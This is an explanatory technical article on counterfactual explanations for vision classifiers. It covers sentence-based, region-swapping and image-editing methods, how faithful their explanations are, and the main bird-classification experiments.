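# Counterfactual explanations of image and video classifiers in sentences, regions and edited frames

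## What a counterfactual explanation of a vision classifier is

An image classifier is a trained model that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as a list of 200 bird species. A video classifier does the same for a clip, usually with a list of actions. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different in the picture or clip for the model to return another class. People tend to want one when they expected that other class, or when they cannot see what separates two similar-looking classes. The model being explained is the target classifier, the class it returned is the predicted class, and the class the user asks about ("why not that one?") is the alternative class.

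Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, traces the idea of counterfactual explanation to the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that "if A had happened, B would have followed" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A happened. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, used such sentences to explain automated decisions in the context of European data protection law. In their example, an applicant who earned £30,000 a year was refused a loan but would have got it on £45,000. In the general form, a model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned score *p′* if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. An ideal explanation changes the values as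 little as possible. It describes how the decision depended on outside facts, so the applicant can use it without understanding the model's inner workings.

Finding such an explanation is an optimisation problem. Write $p(x)$ for the model's output on the input $x$, and $y'$ for the output the user asks about. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(p(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

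The squared term is large when the altered input misses the desired output, $d$ measures the distance from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. In practice, one solves for $x'$ repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time, until the output is close enough to $y'$. The model's weights stay fixed. For tabular data, $d$ is the sum of the changes in each variable, each divided by how widely that variable usually varies. This distance favours solutions that change only a few variables.

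One counterfactual reveals only some of the facts a decision depended on. If it changes a person's race, the decision depended on race. If it leaves race unchanged, the decision may still have depended on race, because another counterfactual for the same decision might change it. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

Vision researchers also use "counterfactual" more loosely. For Shukla, it is any version of an input that differs in a few meaningful attributes and is otherwise the same, whether or not the output changes. For example, a researcher might make a face look older and see how the classifier responds. In a counterfactual explanation, the user instead chooses the class, and the method searches for a change in attributes that produces it.

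The 2017 method has a problem with photographs. An image has many thousands of pixel values, and changing a great many of them very slightly can flip the classification without a person seeing any difference. The result, called an adversarial example, satisfies the definition above, and the 2017 paper calls it a counterfactual by a different name, but a person learns nothing from looking at it. Wachter and colleagues concluded that an altered image has to come from a "possible world", meaning it has to look like a real image, and that this matters at least as much as closeness to the original.

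*Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which presents a method for explaining deepfake detectors, requires a counterfactual explanation to make a visible and plausible change, and treats the procedure without that requirement as an adversarial attack. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the distinction because an adversarial example also changes the decision but carries no information about the concepts the model relies on. When the change is meaningful, the user can ask whether the altered feature is causally connected to the two classes. If it is, that can be a sign that the model decides on valid grounds.

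### Why A and not B

The older and more common way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, or saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the predicted class. Each heatmap covers only one class. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows a photograph of a dog for which the heatmaps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so neither explains why the model chose the husky over the flute.

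When two classes look similar, a heatmap may highlight features that they share. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) discusses a photograph that a classifier labels as a Crested Auklet, a dark seabird. A heatmap might mark the crown, the slender neck and the coloured beak. But the Red Faced Cormorant, another dark seabird, has many of these features too, and those shared features cannot explain why the classifier chose one bird over the other. A counterfactual explanation should leave out features the two classes share.

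Heatmaps remain useful for other questions, and *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) presents counterfactuals as a complement to them. A counterfactual adds to a heatmap by showing the change to which the model responds most strongly.

### The parts of the classifier

Several methods need to reach inside the target classifier, and Goyal and colleagues give the usual way of dividing it. A feature extractor $f$ turns the image $I$ into a grid of $h \times w$ positions, with a vector of $d$ numbers at each. The grid is the feature map, and one position with its vector is a cell. A decision part $g$ takes the feature map and returns the logarithm of a probability for every class:

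$$\log P(Y\mid I)=g(f(I))$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Goyal and colleagues trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The network's feature map is a 7 × 7 grid of cells, each containing 512 numbers. For video, the grid has a third dimension, time.

A cell's receptive field is the patch of the input that can influence that cell. A method can use it to show where an important cell lies as a box on the photograph. The location is approximate because receptive fields overlap, and in a deep network a single one can cover most of the picture. A small box therefore shows roughly where the evidence lies, but pixels outside it may also have influenced the cell.

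The division is useful because a researcher can change a few cells of the feature map and run $g$ alone. This shows how the decision part would respond to a different beak without anyone having to paint a bird that has one. But the altered feature map may not correspond to any possible photograph.

### One question in several forms

*Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that explains in a sentence why an image shows one class and not another, such as a Crested Auklet and not a Red Faced Cormorant. The system takes phrases that describe a similar-looking photograph of a cormorant, here "black bird" and "long flat bill", and a scoring model called the phrase-critic picks the one that fits the auklet photograph worst. The auklet is also black, so the phrase-critic picks "long flat bill". The system then negates the phrase and states that the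 bird does not have a long flat bill. The same evidence could also be worded as a conditional, that the bird would have had a long flat bill if it had been a cormorant.

Goyal and colleagues explain the classifier's decision by marking image regions. They take the auklet photograph (the query image) and a photograph that the classifier assigns to the cormorant (the comparison image). They then search for the pair of cells, one from each image's feature map, for which replacing the auklet's cell with the cormorant's raises the probability of "Red Faced Cormorant" the most. The output is a box around the beak in each photograph. The boxes indicate that if the marked part of the auklet looked like the marked part of the cormorant, the classifier would assign the cormorant a higher probability.

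*SCOUT* (2020) also marks regions in a pair of images. When the image shows a Laysan Albatross and the alternative class is the Sooty Albatross, SCOUT places boxes on the throat and the bill. Laysans have white throats and yellow bills, while both are black in Sooties.

An explanation of a video classifier needs to span multiple frames. *Multimodal Explanations by Predicting Counterfactuality in Videos* (Kanehira, Takemoto and colleagues, 2018) explains why a classifier labelled a clip as pole vault and not as long jump. The output pairs an attribute, "using pole", with a tube, which is a box that follows a region from frame to frame, with at most one position per frame and no sudden jumps. Viewers of a long clip therefore learn what to look for, as well as where and when to look.

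The remaining form is an edited image. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) describes such edits as "small" but "realistic" semantic changes that alter the classifier's decision. The edit depends on what the classifier has learned. For the auklet, one would expect the same bird on the same rock with a longer, flatter bill, but if the classifier had learned to tell the two species apart by the water behind them, a good method would leave the bill alone and change the water. An edited video extends the idea to a whole clip.

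### Justification and introspection

The sentence about the bill and the boxes around the beak rest on different kinds of evidence, though they seem to agree. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) distinguish introspection explanations, which describe how the model reached its output ("This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output ("because it has red eyes"). They chose justification because people who know nothing about computer vision can use it, and the 2018 system has the same aim. A birdwatcher would accept the auklet sentence as a reason, and it is true of the photograph, but neither fact shows that the classifier would have changed its answer if the bill had been long and flat.

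Kanehira and colleagues point out that the two aims call for different tests. Researchers test a justification by comparing it with reasons that people have given. They test an introspective explanation by changing the part of the input it marks as important and comparing the model's output before and after. Kanehira and colleagues place their tubes mainly under introspection, but the attributes come from human labels and are meant to make the result readable.

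An explanation can also be judged by its plausibility and its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses these terms for language models, but the definitions also apply to vision classifiers. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. The paper gives the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people, whose output will be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. People cannot judge faithfulness by inspection either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

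*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where one of the two properties holds without the other. The researchers compared two classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well. The first was a neural network, and its heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. The second used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising local image features, and its heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the second classifier's evidence for "horse" dropped sharply, while the neural network's hardly moved. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the second classifier switched from "car" to "horse".

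Suppose a user asks why a tagged picture was classified as a horse and not a car. Almost anyone would accept the answer "because there is a horse in it, with a rider". That answer is faithful for the neural network but wrong for the Fisher vector classifier. The faithful answer for the Fisher vector classifier is that removing the tag would remove most of the evidence for "horse", which sounds implausible. But when Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped this classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures, they found that it relied on the tag in only some of them. In others it relied on the horse and rider, or on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The same explanation can therefore be faithful for one photograph and unfaithful for another, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees and can vary across models and inputs.

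A method's design affects how faithful its explanations can be, but does not guarantee that they are faithful. Goyal and colleagues object that the 2018 system's sentences come from a separately trained model, and call their own boxes "faithful by design" because they come from the target classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat that as a claim to test. Copying the cell does change the classifier's output, but the viewer interprets the cell as "beak" and not as a colour or a bit of sky next to the beak.

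Edited images have a related weakness. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, criticize many methods for relying on additional encoders and image generators to make the picture plausible while neglecting the classifier's own feature space and decision boundaries. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, give the example of a classifier that detects blond hair in celebrity photographs. In the training data, blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy makeup. Some methods change the hair and the apparent gender in the same edit, so a viewer cannot tell which change flipped the class.

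### What to settle before starting

The user first has to specify exactly which classifier to explain. The two horse classifiers had the same task and photographs, but an explanation of one would have been false of the other.

The alternative class needs to be chosen just as carefully. Goyal and colleagues tried both random classes and the classes closest to the predicted one in their attributes. Their method marked the same cell of the query image 78% of the time when they changed the comparison image but kept the alternative class, and 42% of the time when they changed the alternative class. A prediction of "auklet" therefore has no single counterfactual explanation. If the classifier has made a mistake, the correct class is the natural alternative. For a Red-winged Blackbird misclassified as a Bronzed Cowbird, the method copied in the red wing spot, which the original photograph did not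 clearly show.

The choice of method depends on how much access the user has to the classifier. The 2018 sentences require only the image and the predicted class, which makes them convenient but also ties them only weakly to the classifier. Swapping cells requires the feature map and the decision part, and Kanehira and colleagues' tubes also use features from inside the network. Many methods for editing images follow gradients, which measure how the output would change with each small change to the input, and computing them usually requires the model itself. Bender and colleagues avoid gradients by fitting a simple linear stand-in for the classifier, editing images along directions that affect the stand-in's output, and then running the real classifier on the results to see which edits flip its prediction. A user who can only submit images and see the outputs can still run that last check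 on any edited image, whatever method produced it.

A counterfactual explanation can take the form of a sentence, a marked region such as a box, or an edited image. A sentence names the attribute, but only if the system has a word for it, and a vocabulary of bills, bellies and wing colours has none for a source tag. A box would have marked the tag. For the auklet, however, a box doesn't show whether the beak's length or its colour mattered. An edited image can show which, provided the edit changed only one of them.

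## Writing and ranking sentences about what an image lacks

The sentence "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings" makes two claims: Scarlet Tanagers have black wings, and the bird in the photograph does not. Nobody had collected examples from which a network could learn to write such sentences. People mostly describe what they can see in a photograph, and a full collection would need a sentence for every class each image does not belong to. For the standard bird collection, with 11,788 photographs and 200 species, that would be more than two million sentences. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*, instead built such sentences with components trained on ordinary descriptions. A generator describes what birds of a class look like, a checker scores how well each phrase fits the photograph, and a grammatical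 rule adds the "not".

### Writing a sentence for one class

Hendricks and colleagues wanted their 2016 generator to write sentences that were both true of the photograph and specific to the class. Calling their Western Grebe a large bird with a white neck and a black back, sitting in the water, is accurate, but the description would also fit a Laysan Albatross. A list of typical grebe features might include some that the photograph doesn't show. A good explanation mentions the red eye, which is visible in the photograph and which the albatross lacks.

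The generator is an LSTM, a network that writes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a memory of the words so far. It also receives features of the photograph, which come from a bird classifier with 84% accuracy, and a vector that stands for the predicted class. Hendricks and colleagues trained it on human descriptions with two objectives. The relevance loss $L_R$ gets smaller as the generator assigns more probability to each next word of the human sentence. For the discriminative loss, the generator writes a whole sentence $\tilde w$, and a separate text classifier tries to name the species $C$ from the sentence alone. The reward is the probability that the text classifier gives to the right species. Training minimises

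$$L_R-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(C\mid\tilde w)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much specificity counts. Sampling a word is a discrete step with no gradient, so the researchers used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes sampled sentences more probable in proportion to their reward.

The text classifier named the right species for only 22% of the human-written sentences it had not seen in training, possibly because many describe features that a lot of species share, such as white feathers and grey wings. It reached 59% on the generator's sentences, so those did become more specific. But the text classifier does not receive the photograph as input, so a generator that has the label can get a high reward by listing the usual features of the species, whether or not they are visible.

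Two experienced bird watchers did not penalise this much when they ranked the sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs. The full generator had the best average rank, 2.78. A version that received only the label, without the photograph, came second with 2.92.

### Checking each phrase against the photograph

In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks and colleagues added the phrase-critic to catch mentions of features that are typical of a species but missing from the photograph. The system first uses the 2016 generator to sample 100 sentences about the photograph. A rule-based program then extracts attribute phrases from each sentence, which are either adjectives followed by a noun ("red and orange head") or a noun, a verb and an adjective ("feathers are speckled").

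A grounding model then finds the part of an image that a phrase refers to. It compares the phrase with candidate boxes and returns the best-matching box and a score. The researchers used an existing model trained on Visual Genome, a large and varied collection of photographs with labelled regions, because the bird collection has no boxes for body parts.

Grounding scores are hard to compare across phrases. A correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye", because a belly has a less definite outline. The phrase-critic converts the scores to a common scale. It computes one number $S_r$ for how well the sentence fits the photograph, using the words of every phrase, the visual features inside the phrase's box and its grounding score.

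To train the critic, the researchers needed false sentences as well as true ones. Descriptions of other photographs worked badly, since they were often too obviously wrong to teach the critic anything, or happened to be true of this photograph too. So the researchers made ten false sentences per photograph by flipping attributes. They might change "red head" to "black head" and leave other parts of the sentence alone. The loss for a true sentence with score $S_r^p$ and a flipped one with score $S_r^n$ is

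$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\max\big(0,\;S_r^n-S_r^p+1\big)$$

The loss is zero when the true sentence scores at least 1 higher than the flipped one. For example, if the true sentence scores 0.9 and the flipped one 0.4, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the two scores further apart. If the flipped sentence scored −0.3 instead, the loss would be zero.

To choose among the 100 sentences, the system combines the critic's score with a test of fluency:

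$$S=\mathbb{1}(S_f>T)\,S_r,\qquad S_f=\sum_i\log P(w_i\mid w_0,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Here $S_f$ is the log probability that the generator gives to the sentence, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if $S_f$ is above the threshold $T$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $T$ to −5, so a sentence needs a probability above roughly 0.7%. Without this test, a sentence that mentions the same long neck twice could rank first, since each mention fits the photograph. Read literally, the formula gives a rejected sentence a score of 0, which ranks it above a fluent sentence with a negative score. The procedure described in the paper's text avoids this problem because the system discards the less fluent sentences and then takes the highest critic score among the rest.

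*Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017) reports some negative scores for sentences about a photograph of a Brewer Blackbird. The best sentence, which describes a black bird with a white eye and a long pointy black beak, scores 1.46, while the worst, which describes a shiny blue bird with a yellow eye, scores −2.88.

### From a low score to a missing attribute

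To write a counterfactual sentence, the system negates the candidate phrase that fits the query image worst, as in the Crested Auklet example. To get the candidates, the generator writes sentences for photographs of the alternative class, and the system extracts their attribute phrases. The critic then scores each phrase on the query image. In the 2018 experiments, the alternative class was the class of the most similar photograph from another species, based on a network's late-layer features. The two birds therefore tend to share at least one attribute.

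Suppose the query image shows a Cardinal and the user asks why it is not a Scarlet Tanager. The scores below are invented, and so are the candidates except "black wings", which the real system chose for this pair.

| Candidate phrase for the Scarlet Tanager | Invented critic score on the Cardinal photograph |
|---|---|
| red bird | 1.2 |
| small beak | 0.1 |
| black wings | −1.6 |

The system picks "black wings", turns it into "does not have black wings" and puts "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because" in front.

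A counterfactual sentence can be more useful than a factual one. The 2016 generator described a Blue Winged Warbler as a yellow bird with a black wing and a black pointy beak, which would also fit a Common Yellowthroat. The counterfactual sentence states that the bird does not have a black face, which distinguishes the two species. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that the generator had not learned to mention plain yellow faces because so many yellow birds have them.

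The design of the selection step limits it in two ways. It always picks the candidate with the lowest score, even when every candidate fits the image. If the three invented scores had been 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7, the system would have listed as missing an attribute that the bird probably has. The lowest score also marks the attribute that is most clearly absent, which may not be the one that matters most to the classifier. For example, a classifier might tell Cardinals from Scarlet Tanagers by the Cardinal's black face, but the counterfactual sentence could not mention this because its candidates are all attributes of tanagers.

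### The bird experiments

Hendricks and colleagues compared three ways of picking the phrase: a baseline, a classifier checker and the phrase-critic. The baseline picks a candidate at random. The classifier checker is a small network that takes a photograph and a phrase and scores whether they match, from 0 to 1.

They used two measures. The first, phrase error, is the share of chosen phrases that appear in people's descriptions of the photograph, and it should be zero. For the second, they added the chosen phrase to a factual sentence as if the bird had the attribute, for example by adding green feathers to the description of a red bird with a red beak. A text classifier then named the species from the altered sentence. Its accuracy should fall if the phrase belongs to another species.

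| Way of picking the phrase | Phrase error | Text classifier's accuracy with the phrase added |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 16.26% | 39.54% |
| Classifier checker | 8.99% | 38.16% |
| Phrase-critic | 7.37% | 36.62% |

The text classifier was right 54.38% of the time without an added phrase and 36.62% of the time with the phrase the critic chose. Adding a random candidate phrase that describes another species causes about 15 of the 18 points of this drop, and the critic's choice contributes about 3. The measure also counts every wrong answer equally, so the text classifier may not have moved towards the alternative class.

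The phrase errors are better evidence for the critic, which makes fewer than half as many as random choice does. But they probably understate how often the sentences are wrong. If a bird has a grey throat that none of its describers mentioned, the sentence "it does not have a grey throat" counts as correct.

Hendricks and colleagues also had crowd workers rate the factual sentences for 2,000 test photographs. The workers judged whether each attribute phrase was visible, and a sentence counted as correct if all of its phrases were. The paper reports two sets of figures. In its table, 61.97% of the phrase-critic's sentences are correct, against 52.10% when the system ranks by fluency alone and 49.85% when it ranks by average grounding score. In the running text, the corresponding figures are 59.67%, 51.49% and 47.74%. The order is the same in both, and the critic leads the fluency ranking by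 8 to 10 points. About four in ten of the critic's sentences still contain at least one phrase that workers judged not visible.

### What the measures leave out

None of these tests runs the image classifier. Phrase error compares two texts, the accuracy measure uses a sentence classifier, and the crowd workers compared phrases with photographs. A system could score perfectly on all three even if the image classifier used none of the attributes the system mentioned.

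Hendricks and colleagues write that their text is "not meant to reflect the internal reasoning process of the neural network". They considered altering the input and observing the output, and would have liked to change only the colour of a wing in a photograph. That was difficult with natural images in 2018, so they worked with phrases.

The sentence is only loosely tied to the classifier. If another classifier gives the same label and the explanation system stays the same, the sentence will not change except through the randomness of sampling. The two horse classifiers that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared, one of which often relied on a source tag, would get the same explanations whenever they agreed. The counterfactual sentence depends even less on the classifier than the factual one does, because once the user has named the alternative class, the system needs only that class and the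 photograph. If the classifier had called the Cardinal a sparrow, the answer to "why not a Scarlet Tanager?" would still be about black wings.

The image features provide a weaker link, since the generator and the classifier checker both use features from a bird classifier. Retraining them on another classifier's features might change the wording somewhat. But the training goal would still be to match human descriptions, so the wording would reflect differences between the two classifiers' decisions only by accident.

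The class label strongly affects the generated sentence. In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues kept the photograph fixed and gave the generator different class labels. When photographs of a Cliff Swallow and a Baltimore Oriole were labelled "Painted Bunting", a very colourful bird, both sentences mentioned colours that were not in the pictures. The colours in the oriole's sentence were close to the real ones, so the photograph had some influence too.

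### Where the sentences go wrong

The phrase-critic was meant to stop the generator from stating the typical features of a class without regard to the picture, and for some photographs it does. Hendricks and colleagues show a Pigeon Guillemot with a black beak that the generator alone described as orange, and the sentence the critic chose corrects the error. In a counterfactual sentence, however, the generator also supplies the candidate phrases, including the claim that Scarlet Tanagers have black wings. The critic and phrase error both check only that black wings are missing from the query image, not that Scarlet Tanagers have them.

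Boxes are another source of error because the grounding model returns its best box even if the thing is not there. For a caption that wrongly mentioned a blue backpack, it put the box near a man's shoulder. The critic has to detect from such a poor match that the backpack is absent. It is fairly good at this. On a set of captions in which some had one wrong word, Hendricks and colleagues found that the critic correctly classified 87% as right or wrong, compared with 57% for the grounding scores alone. But in one bird photograph it accepted "red beak" for a black beak that was holding a red fruit. The accuracy of the boxes also varies between body parts. They contained the marked position of the beak 96% of the time, the head 74%, the belly 67% and the eye only 57%, although eye colour is one of the best ways to tell some black birds apart.

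The flipped training sentences are guaranteed to be false only if attributes exclude each other, so that a bird with a red head cannot have a black one. This usually holds for plain colours, but many birds have heads of two colours. The researchers also flipped body parts, changing "yellow belly" to "yellow beak", for example, and a bird can easily have both. Some of the "false" sentences must have been true, and the critic learned to give them low scores. This matters more for counterfactual sentences than for factual ones, because the counterfactual step selects phrases with low scores.

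Negation is also ambiguous when a phrase contains several attributes. To explain why a White Necked Raven was not an American Crow, the system chose "pointy black beak" as the missing feature. The raven's beak is blunt and thick, but a reader told that the bird does not have a pointy black beak cannot tell whether the shape or the colour is wrong.

### Writing and pointing in one model

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected sentences written as explanations, which the bird descriptions were not. For 18,030 photographs of 397 activities, they asked people to complete a sentence that began by naming the activity and ended in "because". They also collected explanations for the answers to questions about photographs, such as "Is this a healthy meal?", and had people mark the regions that best justified the answer in some of the images. The sentences do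 not name an alternative class, but some of the data is built around a contrast, including pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers, and similar activities such as road biking and mountain biking.

Their model predicts an answer using an attention map, a 14 × 14 grid of weights for how much each part of the image contributes. It then computes a second attention map from the image, the question and the predicted answer. The second map guides an LSTM that writes the explanation, and the user sees both this map and the sentence. The model learned where to point only from the answers and the written explanations, without training on the marked regions.

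The model wrote better sentences with an explanation map than without one. Judges found its sentence at least as good as a human one for 38% of the activity photographs, against 21% for a version without the map. For the questions, the figures were 45% with the map and 40% without it.

Comparing the two maps gives more direct evidence about faithfulness. For activities, the map used to predict the answer had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the regions that people had marked, while the map shown with the explanation had a correlation of 0.39. For questions, the figures were 0.22 and 0.34. An attention map is not a full record of what a network used, but these results are a reason for caution, because the explanation's map highlighted regions where people would look for evidence, while the prediction's map often highlighted other regions.

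Park and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes. Participants saw the image, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer, and guessed whether the model had been right, as it was in half the cases. Explanations raised their accuracy from 51.5% to 80.5% for activities and from 57.5% to 70% for questions. However, the model writes its explanation for the answer it predicted, so if it mistakes an activity for vacuuming, the explanation will mention a vacuum cleaner. Participants could succeed by working out the model's answer from the explanation, without learning why the model had chosen it.

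### Comparisons written by vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text and writes text, so it can replace the generator, the critic and the negation rule. *DoubleTake* (2026) gives such a model two medical images, a query and a reference, and prompts it to list three concrete findings in the query image and then two to four differences between the images. The model must then choose between two answers, or abstain if its confidence is below 60 out of 100, and name the most important visible feature. It may use the reference image to work out what to look for, but it must base its decision on the query image alone.

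Other researchers train models to make such comparisons. In *DiVE-k*, Kumar, Sadhu and Nevatia (2025) have a model name the species in a photograph 20 times and turn up to five of its most frequent answers into a multiple-choice question. They then train the model by reinforcement learning to pick the right option. In one example, it distinguishes several thistle-like flowers by the shape of the head, the density of the florets and the pattern of the bracts. Accuracy rose from 68.5% to 80.5% on bird species that occurred in training, and from 58.7% to 65.5% on other bird species. Training with randomly chosen options gave 72.5% and 57.5%. Contrasts seem to work best with classes that the model itself confuses, which supports the choice of a similar-looking alternative class in 2018.

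*Fine-R1* (He, Geng and Peng, 2026) uses a fixed order: visual analysis, candidate classes, comparison and prediction. A larger model wrote the training examples, using visual details it had extracted while knowing the right answer. The researchers sampled its text until it ended in the correct name, and kept 404 examples after a manual check. Choosing from a list, the trained model correctly named 90.5% of birds from species in the training data and 87.5% from other species, compared with 70.5% and 66.3% for the model before this training.

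These figures measure whether the name is right. The reward in DiVE-k depends only on the chosen option and the format of the answer, and Kumar and colleagues leave checking whether the reasoning is factually correct and grounded in the image to future work. Fine-R1 partly addresses grounding with a training term that compares the probability of a response given the right photograph with its probability given a photograph of the most similar other class, and favours a large difference. This discourages comparisons that would be equally likely for either bird. The term ties the response as a whole to the image, but it cannot show that the model used the wing bar it mentions to decide. *TaxonRL* (2026), which also rewards the correct family and genus as intermediate steps, warns that a model can separate two species correctly for the wrong reasons.

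When a vision-language model explains its own decision, the same network at least produces both the label and the sentence. How much that helps depends partly on which comes first. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. If the explanation comes first, the answer may depend on it, or the model may already have chosen the species from the image and written a comparison to match. When the model is instead explaining a separate image classifier and sees only the photograph and the two class names, its explanation is no more tied to that classifier than the 2018 sentences were.

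The written comparison can also leave out influences on the answer. *From Glance to Focus* (2026) reports that models generally become more accurate when the correct class appears earlier in the list of candidates, but an explanation about beaks and bellies would not mention that order. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning can also introduce spurious explanations and make visual perception less accurate, and finds that the length of the reasoning is the main factor in this harm.

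Sentences about missing attributes are especially hard to write and rank because vision-language models have been poor at negation. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested models on 79,000 examples from images, videos and medical scans. Many did no better than chance at choosing between captions that stated what was absent. *NegVQA* (2025) found significant limitations in 20 models. In medicine, *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) tests for a more specific error. A question asks which finding is absent from a chest X-ray, and the correct option is the name of the finding, such as "edema". A model may instead pick "No edema" because it contains the word "no", which contradicts the correct answer. The rule-based negation of 2018 avoids part of this problem because its grammar is reliable and only its choice of phrase can be wrong.

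### Scoring the contrast and tying it to the classifier

A user who cannot see the image has no way to check any of this. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, propose two scores for such cases. For visual fidelity, a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, and a vision-language model answers them. The score is the share of yes answers. For contrastiveness, they remove the answer options from the explanation and ask a text model how strongly what is left implies each option:

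$$S_{\text{contr}}=\frac{P(\text{explanation implies the chosen answer})}{\sum_j P(\text{explanation implies answer } j)}$$

In their example, a model predicts that a photograph shows noon, and its explanation mentions a clock and the shadows but not the time on the clock. The text implies "noon" with probability 0.98 but also "afternoon", the right answer, with probability 0.72, so its contrastiveness is only 0.57. Contrastiveness is a useful test for any sentence meant to answer "why A and not B?", because a list of attributes that A and B share would score badly.

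In a user study, showing quality scores based on these two measures next to the explanations made people 11.1 percentage points better at judging whether the model's answer was correct. The contrastiveness score clearly separated right from wrong answers on one set of general questions, but on average did not separate them at all on photographs taken by blind people. Both scores measure how well the explanation fits the image and the answer options, not what the model relied on.

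Some recent methods therefore start from the classifier and add the words afterwards. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives an example of the errors made by an earlier method that describes the image as a whole. When a classifier had found a person in a picture that also contained a car, the earlier method explained "person" with phrases such as "sedan shape". The new method isolates the features that were critical to the class and puts only those into words. Matching the classifier's label does not guarantee a useful explanation. In *CAuSE* (2025), simplified versions of the method agreed with the label but gave empty reasons such as "A man is a man".

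*DDxBasis* (2026) applies the idea to a choice between two diagnoses. It looks for directions in a medical image classifier's features that run from favouring one diagnosis to favouring the other. A vision-language model helps to name each end with a clinical term, and the researchers keep a term only if the difference is statistically significant and also appears in validation images. The contrast comes from the classifier, but the terms that describe it are still an outside interpretation. To check borderline cases, the method shifts an image along one direction, generates the altered image and classifies it again.

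*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a smallest set of features that, if changed, is sufficient to change the prediction. The method erases concepts and observes how the classifier responds. By this definition, "it does not have black wings" would be an explanation only if adding black wings changed the prediction. Erasing cannot test that, because a Cardinal has no black wings to erase. Someone would have to add them, either in the classifier's feature map or in the photograph. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) edits the photograph, using an image editor to alter the feature that a model's explanation names.

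## Finding the deciding regions by swapping parts of two images

Adding black wings to a photograph of a Cardinal is difficult, but Goyal and colleagues can easily add them to the classifier's feature map by copying in cells from a comparison image's feature map. They look for the fewest copied cells that change the class, and mark where those cells lie in the two photographs. They use a real comparison image because optimising the query image's pixels directly is unlikely to produce anything people can interpret.

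### The smallest set of swaps

Write the query image's feature map $f(I)$ as a table with one row for each of its $hw$ cells, and do the same for the comparison image's feature map $f(I')$. The vector $\mathbf a$ has one entry per query cell, which is 1 if a swap overwrites the cell and 0 if the cell stays. The permutation matrix $P$ reorders the comparison image's cells, so that any of them can go into any position. The mixed feature map is

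$$f(I^*)=(\mathbb 1-\mathbf a)\circ f(I)+\mathbf a\circ P f(I')$$

where $\circ$ multiplies each row by its entry in the vector. The notation suggests an image $I^*$, but only the feature map exists. Writing $c'$ for the alternative class and $g_c$ for the log-probability of class $c$, Goyal and colleagues want to solve

$$\min_{P,\,\mathbf a}\;\|\mathbf a\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad\arg\max_c\,g_c\big(f(I^*)\big)=c',\qquad a_i\in\{0,1\}$$

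The norm $\|\mathbf a\|_1$ counts the swapped cells. It has to be small because copying the whole comparison image would also change the class, but wouldn't show which regions decide it.

Checking every set of swaps takes too long. On a 7 × 7 grid there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 ways to make one swap and about 2.8 million ways to make two. Goyal and colleagues therefore search greedily. They try all 2,401 single swaps, keep the one that gives the alternative class the highest log-probability, and repeat the search, excluding edits already made, until the class changes. The feature extractor runs only once per image, and each trial runs only the decision part $g$. The greedy search can miss a smaller solution if two cells have a large effect together but little effect separately.

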